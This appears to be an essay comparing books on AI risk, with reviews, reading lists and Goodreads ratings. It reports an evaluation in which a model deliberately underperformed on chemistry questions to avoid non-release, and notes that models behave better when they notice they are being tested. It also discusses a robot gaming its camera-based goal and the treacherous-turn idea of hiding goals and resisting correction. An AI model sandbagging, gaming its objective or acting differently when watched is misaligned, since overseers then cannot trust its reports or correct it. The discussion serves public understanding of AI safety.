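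McCluskey kept his review short because Christian was too cautious to make many mistakes, or to get him excited or angry. His complaints are about smaller points. Christian thinks AI systems need a good curriculum, but McCluskey suspects that starting with easy training examples mostly compensates for a system's weakness and will matter less as developers use more computing power. He also dislikes Christian's suggestion that the law should let people see and change any model of their preferences, so that a recovering alcoholic, for example, could avoid alcohol ads. McCluskey would like Facebook to stop showing him food made with the wrong kind of eggs, and he expects such a law to make Facebook's system cruder and less useful to him.

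Another reviewer, who works in machine learning and writes under a pseudonym, came to Christian's book hoping to find fault with it. He had grown tired of private conversations about AI safety in which people repeated a shaky argument that was hard to check. He expected more of the same from the book but found mostly ideas that had passed practical tests.

He went through the book looking for errors and omissions, and kept finding that Christian dealt with them a few pages later. For instance, he thought the material on rewards and punishments had missed that people really manage one another by setting an example, and then he reached a whole chapter on imitation. He could think of only one possible fault, which was that a book so dependent on recent research might be out of date in a decade or two.

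This reviewer objected to the assumption that any superintelligence must try to reshape the world to suit a goal, though he did not think the danger was imaginary. He could imagine very intelligent machines that don't do this, and he thought the argument failed without that assumption. Ord made a related point in his 2024 talk when he said that language models are not inherently agents, but this is a weaker defence now that companies build agents on purpose.

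Christian's book won over both reviewers even though it leaves out the argument they might have expected. But readers who disagree with Bostrom can say which premise is wrong, or offer a different number from Ord's, while Christian gives them less to argue with about how bad things could get.

### Christian's reasons

Christian was more open in the 2021 interview that Wiblin and Harris published. Wiblin listed three views he associated with MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute: AI might improve very suddenly, nobody can make current methods safe at much higher levels of ability, and superhuman AI could transform the world very quickly. Christian shared none of them. He expected a slow takeoff, in which advanced AI would arrive gradually and look much like existing machine learning. He thought researchers were more or less able to align the systems of the day.

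He admitted he found it hard to separate this assessment from his own optimistic temperament. Experience had also made him more optimistic. He had worried that people would use OpenAI's GPT-2 language model maliciously, but two years after its release he knew of no really alarming case.

Christian also thought the field could perhaps retire thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser, which AI safety had needed in the early 2010s, because there were now plenty of real failures to point to. Those failures can replace the thought experiment for half of Bostrom's argument. The boat that circled a lagoon for points shows that a machine can pursue a badly chosen goal very effectively. It doesn't show that a machine would resist changes to that goal or conceal it, and those are the parts of the paperclip story that make it fatal. Neither the boat nor the pneumonia model could stop its makers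 from correcting it.

In the closing pages of the book, Christian describes his own fear, which is that humanity is in danger of losing control to models in general, including economic ones. He thinks a model always simplifies, and a powerful one can change the world to fit its simplifications. He gave Wiblin the example of a car whose model leaves out jaywalking. The car kills jaywalkers until eventually nobody jaywalks, and the model becomes correct. This could happen without a machine that is superintelligent or seeks power.

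Even so, Christian wanted more people to work on the worst cases. MIRI had 20 or 30 staff, and he said he would "rest easier if several hundred people were thinking about it". He compared safety research to an insurance policy. If the sceptics were right, society would have wasted a few tens of millions of dollars. That reasoning makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is more than negligible, so he evidently had at least a rough view of that chance, and including it in the book would have been useful to readers.

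### Bullshit before deception

Christian told Wiblin that, for the time being, he was more worried about "bullshit" than about the treacherous turn. A liar knows the truth, has an idea of what you believe, and tries to make you believe something false, while a bullshitter says whatever works. Christian's example was an OpenAI robot that was supposed to move an object to a certain place, but moved it to a spot that only looked right from the camera's angle. The robot was probably not deceiving anyone knowingly, because nothing in its training had distinguished the right position from the right appearance. Christian thought deception would come "at the end of that road", after a long series of these simpler failures.

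Wiblin added that if progress is gradual, the first attempts at deception should be clumsy, and people can learn from catching them. Christian said researchers can look for deception inside a network, although he thought their methods were about five years behind the newest models. He added that they can also do something impossible with a human witness, which is to ask a model a question, return it to its earlier state, ask something else and look for contradictions.

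Christian seems to have been right about the order in which problems would appear. Chatbots that confidently made things up were a familiar problem before researchers had good evidence of models that misled people on purpose. But that evidence came sooner than he suggested. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested leading models in situations designed to tempt them into hiding something. In one test, a model read a document saying that it would not be released if it did too well on a set of chemistry questions. It then deliberately got some of them wrong, and its written reasoning showed why.

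The researchers caught this model partly because it wrote its plan down, the sort of early warning Wiblin had hoped for. They had also set up the situation to provoke it, so the result is weak evidence of how often models deceive people in ordinary use. Further training made such behaviour much rarer, but it also made the models more likely to notice that they were being tested. Models tend to behave better when they notice this, which may explain some of the improvement. The researchers Bostrom describes also grew more confident as their AI's test results improved.

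## Which book reviewers and readers recommended

Most press reviewers treated *The Alignment Problem* as a book about harm that software already does. In July 2020, *Publishers Weekly* highlighted face recognition that fails on Black women and the risk scores that courts use for bail, parole and sentencing. The reviewer found it refreshing that Christian thought the conclusions "need not be grim". In his *Wall Street Journal* review that October, headlined "When Machines Miss the Point", David Shaywitz stressed how often algorithms go wrong once people apply them to real problems.

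In May 2021 the computer scientist Virginia Dignum reviewed *The Alignment Problem* in *Nature* together with Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. Crawford writes about the physical materials and human choices behind AI, and disputes the idea that it is disembodied and objective. The pairing suits Christian's opening chapters on biased data better than his later ones on machines that learn goals from people. Dignum liked both books. Christian's website quotes "Meticulously researched and superbly written" from *Nature*, and Crawford quotes the same words about her book.

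Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* had Christian on his podcast in June 2021. Klein called *The Alignment Problem* the best book he had read on "the key technical and moral questions" of AI, according to CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021). Christian's author biography on Goodreads attributes this judgment to the newspaper and omits the words "that I've read", which makes Klein's personal comparison sound more authoritative.

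Stephen Marche went further in the same newspaper in January 2024, putting "The Alignment Problem" first in a list of the five best books on AI. Norton, the publisher, now opens its description of the book with his advice that anyone who reads only one book on the subject should read this one. ChatGPT had been out for more than a year when Marche made his list, and Christian had finished the book well before its release.

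Christian was also a finalist for the *Los Angeles Times* science and technology book prize, and in 2022 he won a National Academies award for science communication. Most of his admirers praise how well he explains the subject. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, recommended the book because Christian uses stories to show how an abstract problem arises in everyday situations. In *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, a reviewer for West Point's Lieber Institute presented the book to military lawyers as a cautionary tale about autonomous weapons, although Christian mentions "killer robots" only briefly.

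### Readers who knew the other books

Members of the effective altruism movement were more likely to have read all four books. Michael Aird, who had earlier questioned Ord's estimates, has ranked 73 books roughly by how useful they were to him. *The Precipice* is first, *Superintelligence* fifth, *Human Compatible* 11th and *The Alignment Problem* 22nd. Christian's earlier book with Tom Griffiths, *Algorithms to Live By*, is 14th.

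Yet Aird writes that Christian's book might be a better introduction to AI risk than Bostrom's or Russell's, and a surprisingly good guide to how AI works. His ranking reflects how much each book added to what he already knew, and he doubted that Christian's would be very useful to anyone who, like him, had already read the equivalent of about four books on these topics. He similarly ranks Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* 33rd while suggesting it might be the most useful of all for a newcomer.

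Aird says *Superintelligence* may have influenced him more than *The Precipice*, but only because he read it soon after discovering effective altruism in late 2018. He would now tell people to read *The Precipice* first. One commenter marked his post down for making the movement's favourite books even more canonical, and worried about an echo chamber. Aird partly agreed. His top seven in particular were books that effective altruists often recommend to one another, so his list is not much of an independent check on their recommendations.

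Joseph Lemien also complained about repetition. In July 2022, he started a forum thread, *Recommendations for non-technical books on AI?*, after reading seven books related to AI, including Christian's, Russell's and Bostrom's. He thought perhaps half of what he read repeated the same few points, such as what a neural network is and why bad data gives bad results. Because of this overlap, whichever of these books a person reads last will seem to have the least new material.

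Another user asked Lemien which book he would give to somebody who would only read one. This person wanted a case for the danger of AI with every step laid out, to find the points of disagreement, and some everyday examples. Lemien chose "The Alignment Problem". He found it far easier to digest, which he attributed to Christian being a journalist and not an academic, and he thought this mattered more than the extra detail in Russell's and Bostrom's books. He suggested either of those two for people who already knew the basic ideas, adding that they carry more prestige among effective altruists.

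Christian supplies everyday examples, but he hurries past several steps of the argument, including the treacherous turn. A reader who wants every step would probably do better with Russell, who states his premises and defends them.

Ben Garfinkel called Russell's *Human Compatible* probably the best introduction for readers with or without a computing background, because it is accessible, covers several different risks and doesn't depend heavily on one scenario. For people with less time, he recommended the AI chapter of *The Precipice*. He considered *Superintelligence* an important book, but not the place to start. His advice appears to date from July 2020, when he was answering questions about his podcast interview. Christian's book came out three months later, so he wasn't rejecting it by leaving it out.

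### Star ratings

Christian has the highest average of the four on Goodreads, where readers give books from one to five stars. These figures are from the summer of 2026:

| Book | Average | Number of ratings | Share giving one or two stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alignment Problem* | 4.33 | 5,353 | 2% |
| *Human Compatible* | 4.04 | 5,121 | 4% |
| *The Precipice* | 3.93 | 5,165 | 7% |
| *Superintelligence* | 3.85 | 21,628 | 8% |

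The averages come from different groups of people, and an average can change a lot as the group changes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, came out in September 2025. That month, Goodreads' *Ai Safety Books* showed an average of 4.30 from 349 ratings. By May 2026, Goodreads' *Ai Alignment Books* showed an average of 3.92 from 7,046 ratings. If the early ratings stayed as they were, later ratings averaged about 3.90. The first people to rate the book were presumably keener on the subject or its authors.

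*Superintelligence* was a bestseller and has about four times as many ratings as each of the others, so it has probably reached more people who were merely curious. This difference in readership can't explain Christian's lead over Russell and Ord, whose books have about as many ratings as his.

Part of the difference may be that people rate a book's thesis as well as the book itself. One Goodreads reviewer of *The Precipice* complains that Ord never explains where his probabilities come from, and says they lowered their rating from two stars to one because of a remark about Epicurus. Another calls the book a whole new way of looking at the world. Complaints about Christian tend to be milder. One reader thought his book was probably the best introduction to machine learning for non-engineers, but felt "a bit cheated" by the title because a book that kept to alignment could have been a third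 as long. Another reviewer, Dan Elton, found it refreshing that Christian leaves out the paperclip maximiser, even though Elton finds such arguments fairly convincing.

A reader who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense has a reason to mark down "Superintelligence" or "The Precipice", and much less reason to mark down "The Alignment Problem". A few reviews can't establish how often readers mark books down for this reason. A fairer comparison would use only people who had rated all four books, but the published averages don't separate them out.

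### What has dated in Christian's book

The book's material on language models was out of date after about two years, though the pseudonymous reviewer had expected the book to stay current for a decade or two.

The word embeddings that Christian describes give "bank" the same list of numbers in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan. A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, computes a new list each time a word appears, based on the words around it, and can also write whole pages. Christian's account of the stereotypes in embeddings is still useful, because newer models also learn from what people have written, but it explains little about why a chatbot invents a court case or flatters its user.

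The book could also give readers the wrong idea of what machines would soon be able to do. In April 2022, less than eight months before ChatGPT came out, a Goodreads reviewer who found the book comprehensive and easy to follow concluded that toddlers learn about their surroundings faster than any computer. She thought quantum computers might be the only hope for a machine that thinks as well as a toddler.

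Christian's older cases have lasted better. Readers can follow the pneumonia records and the circling boat without knowing about current software, and the simulated backflip matters more now than it did in 2020 because the method used to train it was later used to train chatbots.

### Reading lists since 2025

People who recommend books on AI risk have partly moved on from these four. AISafety.info, a site for beginners, used to list them all. It suggested "The Alignment Problem" for readers with some interest in machine learning and put "The Precipice" among "other accessible introductions". It listed "Superintelligence" in a section for people with more time and warned that Bostrom wrote it before deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, came to dominate the field.

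The first book on that list was *Uncontrollable* (2023) by Darren McKee. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Christian's book warmly in 2021, calls McKee's the best current introduction to AI risk for people who know little about AI (McCluskey 2025, also titled *Uncontrollable*). A newer version of the site's list, *What are some good books about AI safety?*, starts with Yudkowsky and Soares, then McKee, then Russell.

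The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the page *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* for people who have read Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Besides that book, the page lists *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and the center's own textbook, but not *The Alignment Problem*, *Human Compatible* or *The Precipice*.

80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* includes none of the four because it lists only essays, papers and reports. Nine of them date from June 2024 or later. An essay can go online within days, but Christian's book was published a year after he delivered the manuscript.

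Christian did better on a general list. Five Books' *Books by Brian Christian* lists his book third among the best AI books of 2025, but ChatGPT picked the titles. The site's 2026 selection, in *Artificial Intelligence/AI Books*, includes a book by Yudkowsky and Soares but none of the four compared here. The philosopher Shannon Vallor wrote Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying* (2026) for people tired of hearing that AI will kill everyone or wreck the climate.

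Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence would lead to human extinction. They explain why, tell a story of how it could happen, and propose responses, such as making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Their book competes most directly with Bostrom's. *ai safety*, a personal reading list, describes it as similar in focus to his but less technical and weirder, and credits it with accounting for the models of 2023 to 2025. Clara Collier, who reviewed it for the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025, notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommend it to general readers, although they are much less certain of its main premise.

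*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a poor replacement for Christian's explanations of machine learning. One blogger hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and was disappointed (*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Huntington (2026), reviewing the book for family doctors, says it does not address current AI at all. That goes too far, since one chapter covers today's systems and how companies "grow" them through training instead of designing them by hand.

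Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about current AI only when those facts help their case. They cite Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona that flew into a jealous rage over a journalist's marriage, as an example of AI growing into something alien, but they don't mention that developers have since made such outbursts very rare.

Collier's main objection is also relevant to Christian's book. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, and that experience with weaker systems won't prepare anyone for it. She argues that this makes sense only if AI jumps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, an idea they cover in two sentences of their introduction. Replying to an earlier version of her essay, Yudkowsky said his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump.

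If experience with weaker systems is useless, Christian's reporting on them is poor preparation for the danger that worries Yudkowsky. If AI improves gradually enough for researchers to learn from its failures, as Christian expected, his approach still works and a new edition would mainly need newer examples. Collier thinks gradual progress is more likely, but she doesn't recommend Christian's book. She suggests that newcomers who want to know why Yudkowsky expects everyone to die read his blog posts, some of which are almost twenty years old.
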